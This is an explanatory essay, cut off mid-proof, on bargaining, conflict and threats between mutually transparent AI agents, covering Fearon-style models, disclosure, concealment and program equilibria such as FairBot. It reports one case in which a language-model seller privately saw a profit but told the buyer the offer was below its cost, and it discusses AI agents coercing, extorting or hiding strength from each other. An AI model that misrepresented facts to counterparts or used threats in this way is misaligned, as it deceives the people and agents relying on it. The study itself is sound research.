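# Mutual transparency between AI agents and the bargaining value of threats

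## Bargaining when conflict is possible

Two AI agents are mutually transparent when each can verify facts about the other, such as what it can do or how it will make decisions, without relying on its word. This matters most in bargaining, where parties sometimes fight even though both would lose by it. The usual explanations are that one side cannot check how strong the other is, how much it minds a fight, or whether it will keep a promise. People and governments can only partly resolve these doubts. An AI agent runs on software that another agent might copy, read and test, which could in principle remove much of the doubt. This raises the questions of whether two agents that could inspect each other fully would stop fighting, and whether the better armed one would get a better deal.

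*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose interests partly overlap, meaning that some other outcome would make one agent better off and no agent worse off. Wars and lawsuits fit this definition, as does a fishery that its users exhaust. For AI agents, the survey adds coercion and extortion, such as one system hacking another to limit its resources. Agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate should do better as they grow more capable, but the survey warns that greater capability can lead to worse outcomes when agents' incentives conflict.

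### Ada and Ben divide 100

Ada and Ben have 100 units to divide. Before they bargain, each may give up 12 units to arm. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. If they don't, they fight. The winner takes all 100 units, and each agent loses 15 whatever the result. If both or neither are armed, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one is armed, it wins with probability 0.7. Both agents care only about how many units they expect to end up with.

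In a similar set-up from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), two parties can agree on how to split $100 or fight over all of it. Each pays $20 to fight and has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each party between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

For Ada and Ben with neither armed, conflict is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to each. These payoffs are the disagreement point, which is what the two agents expect if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives Ada between 35 and 65 is better for both than fighting, except at the two ends, where one of them is indifferent. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. The surplus, meaning the total gain from a deal over the disagreement point, is 100 − 70 = 30, which equals the sum of the two agents' costs of conflict.

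If only Ada arms, conflict is worth 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 to her and 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 to Ben. The surplus is still 30, but the bargaining range for Ada's share moves up by 20 units, to between 55 and 85.

| Who has armed | Ada's chance of winning | Value of conflict to Ada | Value of conflict to Ben | Bargaining range (Ada's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 35 | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| Only Ada | 0.7 | 55 | 15 | 55 to 85 |
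| Only Ben | 0.3 | 15 | 55 | 15 to 45 |
| Both | 0.5 | 35 | 35 | 35 to 65 |

In Fearon's notation, the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range then runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. An agent can improve its position by raising its chance of winning, which moves both ends of the range, or by raising the other side's cost of conflict, which moves only the end that favors the agent. An agent's threat capacity is what it can do to another if they reach no deal, whether by winning a contest or by causing harm. Arming means incurring a cost before bargaining to increase one's threat capacity.

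*Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) models arming and bargaining in the same order. The two sides first choose how much to spend on arms, then choose whether to fight or talk, and divide the prize only if both choose to talk. Nobody can enforce a contract on how much each side arms. By the time they talk, Ada's 12 units are gone, so the table leaves out the cost of arming. It counts only when she decides whether to arm. Suppose the two always split the surplus evenly, as every standard symmetric bargaining solution prescribes in a case like this one. Ada gets 35 + 15 = 50 if neither has armed and 55 + 15 = 70 if only she has, so she spends 12 to gain 20. The pair as a whole loses 12, because arming produces nothing that they can divide.

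### Why agents fight when a deal would save 30 units

Conflict destroys 30 units that Ada and Ben could have shared, and both know this beforehand. When armed, Ada can expect to gain 55 units from a fight, but a 30-unit range of splits would leave both her and Ben better off than fighting. Fearon complained that much of the literature on war explained why fighting might look attractive but never why the parties failed to find a split they both preferred. Skaperdas adds further reasons to settle, such as dislike of risk and the fact that two half-sized farms often yield more than one large farm. An explanation of conflict therefore has to show what could stop rational agents from settling.

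One obstacle to agreement is private information, which is what one agent knows about its own strength, costs or aims and the other does not. Suppose Ada and Ben have both armed in secret and each believes the other is unarmed. Each expects 55 from conflict, and no split of 100 gives both of them 55. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the fight, since both would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon's explanation also requires that each side have reasons to misrepresent what it knows. If claiming to be strong won Ben a better offer, he would claim it whether or not it was true, so Ada learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves a version of this for a game in which one side makes a single demand and the other accepts or fights. Letting the second side make a costless announcement beforehand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least if the first side does not choose its demand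 at random. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, do carry information, but often because they create a real risk of war that a weaker or less determined side would not accept.

Agents also have reasons to hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how far its army had improved. Most historians think its government was willing to compromise, but it could not use what it knew in the negotiations. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a bare claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

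It is less clear how much actual conflict private information explains. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an adversary's firmness as evidence that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, as rational leaders would if secret capabilities were often decisive. He suspected that disagreements about strength might come more from misjudging a complicated situation than from secrets. Skaperdas knew of no systematic study comparing the possible causes across particular conflicts. If the two sides have the same facts but reason badly about them, showing each other more facts may not help much.

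Another obstacle is that agents may be unable to commit to peace, so Ada and Ben can fight even if they know everything about each other. If neither has armed, but surprise gives whoever strikes first a 0.7 probability of winning, each can get 55 by attacking, and again no split gives both 55. They would both prefer a 50–50 peace to a fight in which neither has the advantage, but neither can trust the other not to strike. In Fearon's terms, no peace is self-enforcing when the swing in the odds from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of conflict, which are 0.30 for Ada and Ben. He doubted that this often causes a war by itself. More plausibly, it narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting, which makes other obstacles more likely to cause war.

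Fearon took shifts in strength over time more seriously. Suppose Ada and Ben now divide 100 units in every round, the winner of a conflict takes everything from then on, and each values a round at nine tenths of the one before. Ada is unarmed today but will be armed by the next round, and Ben cannot arm. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, so from the next round on Ada can push Ben down to 28.5 units a round, the least he would accept from an armed opponent. If Ben fights today at even odds, he can expect 500 − 15 = 485 in present value. If he waits, he can expect only about 357, even if he gets all 100 units today. So he launches a preventive strike, an attack made to stop the other side from becoming stronger. A promise of 48.5 units a round would have satisfied him, and Ada would have preferred that to a fight, but once armed she would have no reason to keep the promise.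 Territory can also shift strength. Fearon writes that Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939 partly because the Finns did not trust him not to use the advantage to press for more.

Skaperdas gives another case where conflict arises because agents cannot make binding promises. In his model, both sides must pay for arms in every round of an armed peace, while a war settles the dispute permanently and ends that expense. If the sides cannot sign a lasting disarmament contract, war can leave them better off even though it destroys part of the prize. For two identical sides that value the next round at nine tenths of the present one, his condition for war is met if more than about 18 per cent of the prize survives the fighting. The result depends on war being permanently decisive, which few wars are, but it does not depend on hidden information, because neither side in the model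 hides anything.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. If Ada and Ben were disputing a single object worth 100 to whoever holds it, they could not split it 50–50. Fearon thought this possible in principle but rarely the real cause of conflict, because parties can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots (he mentions Mafia families that allocated construction contracts by lottery). Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. For Ada and Ben, a coin toss for the object is worth 50 each, against 35 for conflict, so both should want it. But the loser of the toss holds nothing and could still expect 35 by fighting, so the lottery prevents conflict only if the loser cannot go back on it.

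### What changes when the agents are AI systems

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply Fearon's question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In their series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, they ask whether such systems would be clever enough to avoid fights that all of them would regret. Clifton lists the causes of conflict in one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, keeping private information and the inability to commit, treating indivisible stakes much as Powell does, and adding two causes that Fearon's account leaves out.

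The first addition is incompatible commitments. Ada might bind herself to fight unless she gets 60 while Ben, not knowing this, binds himself to fight unless he gets 55. They then fight, even though there was a bargaining range from 35 to 65. Fearon did not need this case because he assumed that rational parties reach an efficient outcome where one is available in equilibrium. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and such an agent can still be wrong about what the other has already committed to.

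The other addition is conflict-prone preferences. An agent may be spiteful, like risk, or prefer endless punishment to a settlement it thinks unfair. Suppose neither agent is armed and Ben is spiteful, counting every unit Ada gets as half a unit lost to himself. Conflict is now worth 35 − 17.5 = 17.5 to him. A deal that gives Ada 55 is worth the same, 45 − 27.5 = 17.5, so he will concede no more than 55 and the range shrinks from 35–65 to 35–55. If Ada is equally spiteful, it shrinks to 45–55. The range would close only if each minded the other's gains as much as its own losses, and Clifton thinks such extremes unlikely. Milder spite still matters because a narrow range leaves less room for error about the other side's strength or commitments. He suggests that training could produce such spite, for instance by rewarding systems for beating their opponents rather than for doing well in absolute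 terms.

Clifton argues informally that his full list covers every way agents that maximise expected payoff can end up in a costly fight, apart from a few implausible cases.

### Seeing strength and reading decisions

Inspection could provide capability transparency, which lets the other agent verify what you can do, or code transparency, which lets it verify the procedure you will use to decide. Ben might tour Ada's arsenal without learning which offers she would refuse, or read her whole decision procedure without learning whether she has an arsenal.

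Game theorists have worked mostly on code transparency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines mutual transparency as each program having access to the internal workings of the others, where a "program" may be software, the numerical weights of an AI model, or even a company's bylaws. The paper also defines partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. Full transparency puts all the probability on the true program, and at the other extreme the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits. Most real cases would fall in between. For example, one agent might be able to question another without seeing its weights, or might know only that both come from the same family of models.

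The two kinds of transparency bear on different causes of conflict:

| Cause of conflict | If the agents can verify capabilities | If the agents can read decision procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength | Removes the cause | Little help |
| Hidden costs or aims | Little help | Can reveal them, where the procedure makes them legible |
| Inability to commit | No help, and may reveal a coming shift in strength | Lets each agent check that a promise will hold |
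| Indivisible stakes | No help | Lets each check that the other will honour a lottery |
| Incompatible commitments | No help | Helps if the agents read each other before they commit |
| Conflict-prone preferences | No help | Exposes them without changing them |

The entries for commitment hold only if Ada's procedure binds her as well as being visible. If she could replace it overnight, reading it today would tell Ben little about what she will do tomorrow. With a binding procedure, Ada can adopt a conditional commitment, a binding rule whose action depends on what the other agent does or has committed to do. The rule "I will not strike first if your procedure guarantees that you will not" would secure the 50–50 peace that surprise attack ruled out above. A set of programs that implement such rules for each other is called a program equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a different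 program.

Clifton is hopeful about some of the ways AI agents could reach this degree of openness, such as making copies of themselves for the other side to examine. But he notes that building a more transparent successor may take time that an agent in a close race cannot spare, and that early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine one another's workings. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may also depend on so many factors that only a simulation requiring a lot of compute would reveal it. Perfect commitment and disclosure would remove informational and commitment problems, but Clifton warns that small improvements could increase the losses from conflict, since agents who can make their threats more credible may make more of them.

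Capability transparency also changes how much an agent will concede to avoid a fight. If Ada has armed and Ben doesn't suspect it, he will concede at most 65 units. She will accept no less than 55, so a deal is possible, but Ben may well offer too little. Once he can verify that she has armed, he will concede up to 85.

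## Hidden strength and broken bargains

Suppose Ben is unarmed and can make one final offer, which Ada must either accept or answer with a fight. He cannot see whether she has armed, but he thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she has. An armed Ada expects 55 from a fight and refuses anything less. An unarmed Ada expects 35 and accepts anything from 35 upwards. (If an offer exactly matches what she expects from a fight, assume she takes it.)

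### Gambling on a low offer

Only two offers make sense for Ben, 35 and 55, because anything in between gives away more than 35 and an armed Ada still rejects it. If he offers 55, Ada accepts whether or not she has armed, and he keeps 45. If he offers 35, he keeps 65 when she is unarmed, but when she is armed they fight and he can expect only 15. On average the low offer gives him 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 15 = 52.5. Ben cares only about his average, so he offers 35, and they fight a quarter of the time. Each fight destroys 30 units, so the expected loss is 7.5.

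Neither agent has made a mistake here. Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains Ben 20 units if Ada is unarmed and loses him 30 if she is armed. If *q* is the probability that she is armed, he makes the low offer when 20 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 30 × *q*, which means when *q* is below 0.4. More generally, if arming raises the least Ada will accept by *D*, and the two of them lose *C* in total from a fight, he makes the low offer when *q* is below *D* / (*D* + *C*). A larger *C* makes him more careful, while a larger *D* makes the low offer more tempting.

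Uncertainty therefore doesn't always lead to a fight. If Ben thought there was an even chance that Ada had armed, he would offer 55 and nobody would fight. An unarmed Ada would then get 20 units more than her strength could win her, so she would have good reason to keep Ben guessing.

If Ben can verify whether Ada has armed, he offers 55 when she has and 35 when she hasn't. She accepts either way, so the expected loss of 7.5 from fighting disappears. Ben's average rises from 52.5 to 60. Ada's doesn't change, because she was already getting 55 when armed (by fighting) and 35 when unarmed. Ben takes the whole gain because he makes the final offer. If they split the surplus evenly instead, Ada would get 70 when she was armed and could prove it, so how much she wants to be inspected depends on how they bargain.

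Ada may not know her own strength either. Suppose she has bought weapons she has never tried, and both agents think there is a 0.25 chance that they work. She expects 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 35 = 40 from a fight, so Ben offers 40 and she accepts. But this offer gives her a reason to test the weapons in secret. If they work, she can refuse 40 and expect 55 from a fight, and if they don't, she can still take the 40. A test is therefore worth 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 to her, before its cost.

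In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) found the same incentive in a general model. The offer that an uninformed opponent will only just accept also gives that opponent the most reason to learn its own strength in secret. If learning is hard enough, nobody learns and peace holds. If it is easy, the opponent learns and fights when the offer falls short. War is most likely in between, where the side making the offer can't tell whether the other has learned its strength. Ben might then offer 35, expecting Ada to know whether her weapons work. She would accept if she had found that they don't, but if she had never tested them, she would fight, because she would expect to get 40. Secret learning can therefore prevent some fights and cause others. A test whose result both agents saw would avoid the problem, because Ada would learn nothing that Ben did not. Agents can also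 create this kind of uncertainty by arming in secret.

### Why better bargaining rules are not enough

In the first example, a rule that always gave Ada 55 would prevent every fight, and Ben would still keep more than he could expect from fighting her. The trouble might therefore seem to come from letting Ben make the only offer, and one might hope that well-designed rules or a skilled mediator could do the same in other cases.

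Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible in general. They considered one seller and one buyer of a single object, each of whom privately knows what it is worth to them. The two valuations are independent, so knowing your own tells you nothing about the other's. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what the two report into a decision about whether to trade and at what price. Ideally, it would meet four conditions:

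- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by reporting its valuation honestly, given that the other does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside has to subsidise the trade.

No mechanism can meet all four. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that each side must receive a share of the gains that depends on its valuation. Otherwise buyers would understate what the object is worth to them and sellers would overstate it. The gains from trade are too small to cover both shares. The theorem applies only if, before the two sides learn their valuations, either might turn out to value the object more. If everyone knew that every buyer valued it above 60 and every seller below 40, a fixed price of 50 would meet all four.

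In *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) describe how the impossibility disappears if an outsider sets the price and the goal is only to complete trades that suit both sides at that price. It returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods.

Similar reasoning applies when both agents may have armed in secret. Suppose each has done so with probability *q*, independently of the other. An armed agent then expects 55 − 20*q* from a fight, because it wins with probability 0.7 against an unarmed opponent and 0.5 against an armed one. A procedure that prevents every fight can't give an agent a larger average share for claiming to be armed, because an unarmed agent would then make the same claim. Each agent must therefore get the same average share whether armed or not, and the two agents' shares add up to 100. Both will join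 when armed only if 55 − 20*q* is no more than 50, so *q* must be at least 0.25. If *q* is 0.1, an armed agent expects 53 from a fight, and no procedure that both would join can prevent every fight.

The theorem rules out any bargaining procedure that guarantees every worthwhile trade while valuations stay private. It does not show how many trades fail. It also does not apply to agents who can check each other's valuations, since they need no incentive to report them honestly. If Ada and Ben can both verify who has armed, they can split 70–30 when only one has and 50–50 otherwise, and they never need to fight.

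### Why silence should give weakness away

This raises the question of why agents don't simply reveal their strength. Verifiable disclosure means revealing information in a form that cannot be faked, though the agent can still withhold it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently showed that weak agents cannot hide their weakness by staying silent, a result economists call unraveling.

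Suppose Ada's chance of winning a fight is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and Ben thinks these are equally likely. They split the surplus evenly, based on his best estimate of her chance. Each would lose 15 in a fight, so Ada's share is 100 times that estimate.

1. If Ada never disclosed anything, Ben would estimate her chance at 0.6 and she would get 60 whatever her true strength.
2. An Ada with a chance of 0.7 can do better by proving it, which gets her 70.
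3. Ben then knows that a silent Ada can't be at 0.7. His estimate for a silent Ada falls to 0.55, so silence now earns her 55.
4. An Ada with a chance of 0.6 now does better by proving it too, since 60 is more than 55.
5. Only an Ada at 0.5 has any reason to stay silent. Ben works this out and gives her 50, the same as if she had told him.

Ben ends up knowing everything even though nobody forced Ada to disclose. Accounting courses apply the same argument to company managers and investors. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for it. The market must know that the manager always has the information, and disclosure must cost nothing.

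Small changes to these conditions can stop the unraveling partway. If proof costs Ada 6 units, she still discloses at 0.7, because she keeps 64, more than the 60 she would get if nobody disclosed. At 0.6, disclosing would leave her with 54, less than the 55 she gets by staying silent, so she stays silent and Ben can't tell her from an Ada at 0.5. If proof is free but Ada has none to offer half the time, perhaps because she has never tested her weapons, silence is no longer clear evidence of weakness. Ben gives a silent Ada 57.5, so an Ada at 0.5 gains 7.5 by staying silent.

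Unraveling also depends on strong agents getting a better deal when they disclose their strength. When Ben makes the final offer, as in the first example, an armed Ada gets 55 whether or not she shows her weapons, so even a slight disadvantage to disclosing them would keep her silent.

Armies have sometimes shown their strength to avoid a battle. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) collects several examples. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 24,000 Confederate troops surrounded Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had heard such claims before and had already beaten back a smaller attack. He said that if the Confederates were as strong as they claimed, they should not object to his looking for himself. The Confederate general Simon Buckner took him along the lines and let him count the guns.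 Wilder then surrendered, avoiding a battle.

### When proof helps the other side fight

Buckner's army lost little by letting Wilder see it. But an opponent often learns from such proof how to fight back. Lindsey built a model in which one side can reveal its strength without using any resources and with complete credibility, yet sometimes still prefers to hide it and fight.

Ada can attack by a route Ben knows about or use a secret alternative, such as a new weapon or a landing at an unexpected place. Ben must choose which to guard against. The known route gives her a 0.6 chance of winning if he guards against the alternative and 0.4 if he guards the route itself. Ben doesn't know how good the alternative is. For a strong Ada, it gives a 0.9 chance if he doesn't guard against it and 0.6 if he does. For a middling Ada, it is as good as the known route, and for a weak Ada, it is worse. Each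 side loses 6 units in a fight, less than in the earlier examples. If Ada reveals whether she is strong, middling or weak, the two split the surplus evenly. If she keeps this secret, suppose Ben guards the known route 70 per cent of the time.

| Ada's secret alternative | Her share if she reveals it | What she expects if she hides it and fights |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 75 |
| Middling | 50 | 48 |
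| Weak | 40 | 40 |

A strong Ada fights even though she could prove her strength for free, because Ben would learn from the proof where to guard. A middling Ada reveals. A weak Ada is indifferent between revealing and fighting, and sometimes fights by the known route in the hope that Ben is guarding the wrong place. If only strong agents fought, Ben would know to guard against the alternative whenever Ada fought. With these numbers, the mix is stable when two in five of those who fight are strong. Lindsey found this pattern for intermediate costs of war when the strong type is rare. If war costs enough, every type reveals. In this example 12 units a side is enough to end the fighting, so no type would fight at the 15 units used in the earlier examples.

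Ben's overestimate of Ada can therefore also lead to a fight. In most bargaining models, an agent who overestimates its opponent concedes more. Here, Ben may also divert defences against an attack that was never possible, which gives a weak opponent a reason to attack. War is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise is worth very little, Ada does better to reveal its strength, and if it is worth a lot, Ben makes an offer generous enough to avoid the risk.

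Lindsey's case studies, the Gulf War and the Seven Years' War, illustrate the model rather than test it, but he also cites a survey by the deception scholar Barton Whaley of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. Nearly three-quarters of them hid the direction or place of the attack, the kind of secret that Lindsey's model concerns. He notes that American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan in 1945 instead of using it without warning. They decided against this partly because Japan could have moved prisoners of war near the likely targets or massed fighters against the bombers.

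A strong side sometimes hides its strength to catch its opponent unprepared. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) models a case in which Ada knows whether she is strong and makes a single demand. If Ben refuses, he chooses whether to pay for extra forces, which are worth having only against a strong enemy. A high demand would signal strength and might win Ada more, but if Ben refused it he would mobilise. A strong Ada therefore sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak Ada would make, giving up part of what she could have won in bargaining so that Ben will be unprepared if they fight. Slantchev found that a strong side feigns weakness less often as the benefit of catching its opponent unprepared grows, because the opponent then mobilises on weaker suspicion.

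Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American officials saw few signs of Chinese preparation and concluded that China was unlikely to intervene. In late November, United Nations commanders thought they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". But over 300,000 Chinese troops had moved into North Korea, marching by night and hiding by day, and they broke the UN offensive. A visible build-up might have deterred the advance, but it would also have exposed the troops to air attack.

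Transparency could help more with the problem in Slantchev's model than with the one in Lindsey's. Slantchev's strong side cannot prove its strength, and Lindsey points out that if it could, Slantchev's model would no longer produce war. The strong side could attach proof to a high demand, and the opponent would accept, because refusing would mean spending resources to mobilise and then fighting anyway. Lindsey warns, though, that an opponent who gives way to a revealed build-up may mobilise afterwards and demand better terms, which would turn the information problem into a commitment problem.

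Green and Long (2017), who study military secrecy, apply this in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* to weapons that stop working once the other side knows about them, which they call clandestine capabilities. A cyberattack that exploits a flaw in someone's software, for example, may be useless once they find the flaw and fix it, whereas a tank still works after the enemy learns of it. Suppose Ada's chance of winning rises to 0.7 only because she has found a flaw in Ben's defences. Fighting while the flaw is still there is worth 55 to her. If she shows it to him and he fixes it before they sign anything, her chance falls back to 0.5 and she gets 50. There are deals that both would prefer to a fight, but Ada can't prove she has the advantage that justifies one without losing that advantage.

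States nevertheless reveal some secret capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that the choice depends on whether the state has other ways of doing the same thing and on how easily the rival could respond. Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, which Long recounts in an International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had few other ways of getting early warning of a major war and thought the Soviets could fix the weakness. The Soviets learned of it through the spy John Walker and his associates, and responded by building longer-range missiles and moving their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s American officials were much more open about tracking submarines, because they thought the Soviets would struggle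 to build quieter boats and hoped to persuade them that competing was hopeless.

Long thinks that revealing such capabilities is most useful in long peacetime competition, where a state can lock in political gains. A state that reveals them to end a crisis, without locking anything in, gives the other side time to fix its own weaknesses and return to the dispute a couple of years later. For Ada and Ben, disclosure would be much more attractive if the deal bound Ben before he could act on what he learned.

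A state can also show what a weapon can do without showing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth was real while apparently misleading them about the technical details. By 1988 the CIA had found no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, suggests proving that a force could hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's specifications secret. The same approach might help AI agents, since an inspector could confirm Ada's chance of winning without telling Ben which flaw she had found. But Ben would know that a flaw existed, and he might start looking for it.

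### Language models that know each other's limits

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how fuller information changes bargaining between AI agents built on ten large language models. In their task, a seller negotiates the price of an item with a buyer who values it at more than the seller would lose by giving it up. The two take turns making offers and sending messages, up to a limit of two, four or six messages in total, and the last message can only accept or reject. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The researchers instructed the agents to care only about their own gain.

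Each agent always knew its own cost or value, and knew that both numbers came from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100. The researchers then varied what else it knew:

- Under minimal disclosure, it learned nothing more about the other side.
- Under coarse disclosure, it learned that a price existed at which both would gain, but not the other side's number.
- Under full disclosure, it knew both numbers.
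- Under one-sided disclosure, one agent had full information and the other had minimal information, without knowing that its counterpart knew more.

For each model and condition, the researchers used 15 pairs of costs and values, with the seller opening half the negotiations and the buyer the other half. They scored each result from 0 to 1. An even split of the gains scored 1, a deal that gave one side 90 per cent scored 0.36, and no deal scored 0.

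Full disclosure often led to more agreements but less even ones. With four messages, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70 per cent of negotiations under coarse disclosure and 93.3 per cent under full disclosure, while the average score among those deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, xAI's Grok 4.7 went from 80 to 100 per cent agreement, while the score among its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. However, at six messages, full disclosure raised the overall score for seven of the ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which went from 0.71 to 0.83. Longer conversations generally made deals under full disclosure more even.

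The side that opened took much of the extra gain, as theory predicts when an opponent can only accept or refuse. In two-message bargaining, full disclosure raised the average share taken by GPT-5.1 sellers who opened from 68.8 to 97.3 per cent, and cut the average share taken by those who responded from 27.4 to 0.4 per cent. This resembles the first example, in which Ben got all 7.5 units that verification saved.

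One-sided disclosure helped the informed agent mainly when that agent could make the offer. In two-message negotiations that the seller opened, giving full information to the seller alone raised its gain above the level under coarse disclosure for all ten models. When the buyer opened, the seller's gain was unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the seller's information, because the buyer had less information under one-sided disclosure than under coarse disclosure.

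Under minimal disclosure, Erdogan and colleagues also recorded a failure of the kind Fearon described. A buyer running on GPT-5.1 valued an item at 26.6, and a seller running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused, and they lost a deal that would have benefited both. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this single conversation doesn't establish that the seller meant to deceive or that its claim caused the breakdown.

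Full information can also prevent deals. In a separate experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time and could not revise it. Telling everyone the exact values and costs, rather than just the rankings of buyers and sellers, led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1 per cent of the possible gains, down from 94.6 per cent. Nine of the ten models did worse under full disclosure. The exact values and costs showed that good trades existed, but each agent had to commit to a price before seeing the others' prices, so many of their demands were incompatible.

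These experiments varied what agents knew about each other's values and costs, but not about each other's strength. Agents could not fight, arm or exploit a weakness that the other side revealed, and the researchers decided who learned what. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether agents would disclose their strength voluntarily or hide it for the reasons that Lindsey gives. They also come from a small set of negotiations chosen so that a profitable deal always existed, and the researchers had set all the models to use little reasoning. The experiments do show that giving both sides accurate information can make an agreement more likely while making its terms much worse for one of them.

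## Agents that read each other's decision procedures

Code transparency would let Ben check how Ada will decide, not just how strong she is. Game theorists study it with program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action. The players cannot step in afterwards, so submitting a program is a binding commitment. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) specifies that a program that never stops running is assigned a default action, and that every program can read its own code as well as the other's. The model also assumes that the code shown is the code that runs, which real agents would need some way to establish.

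### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Ada and Ben each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux and colleagues use these payoffs, with Ada's first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ada defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for Ben. In the ordinary game both therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

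Now suppose Ada and Ben submit programs. Tennenholtz (2004), who introduced the term "program equilibrium", considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The idea is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also cites McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) for it. If Ada and Ben both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. It remains to check whether Ben could get more by submitting a different program.

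| Ben submits | What the programs do | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Both cooperate | 2 |
| A program that always defects | Both defect | 0 |
| A program that always cooperates | Ada's defects, Ben's cooperates | −1 |
| The same program with a comment added | Both defect | 0 |
| Anything else | Ada's defects | At most 0 |

Ben can do no better than to submit the same program as Ada, and she faces the same choices, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, Ben could switch to defecting without affecting what Ada did, but here any change he makes to his program also changes what hers does.

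Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Ada's program always defects, Ben's can get no more than 0, even though it can read Ada's code.

The row with the added comment shows the weakness of this design. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses the same example to show how fragile the equilibrium is, since a comment has no effect on what a program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Ada could give her program a list of acceptable texts, but she would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

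### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that decides whether to cooperate by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because any program's text can be encoded as a number. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

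Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because the rules look circular. Ada's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Ben's does, and vice versa, so mutual defection seems as consistent with the rules as mutual cooperation.

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of S would make S true, because each program would find in it the proof it was looking for. This implication can be proved in arithmetic from the text of the two programs alone. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof, so both programs find one and cooperate.

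Löb's theorem can itself look like a trick. The standard argument for it uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then S is true." Applied to the two FairBots, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. A proof can be checked mechanically, so arithmetic can also prove that L has a proof.
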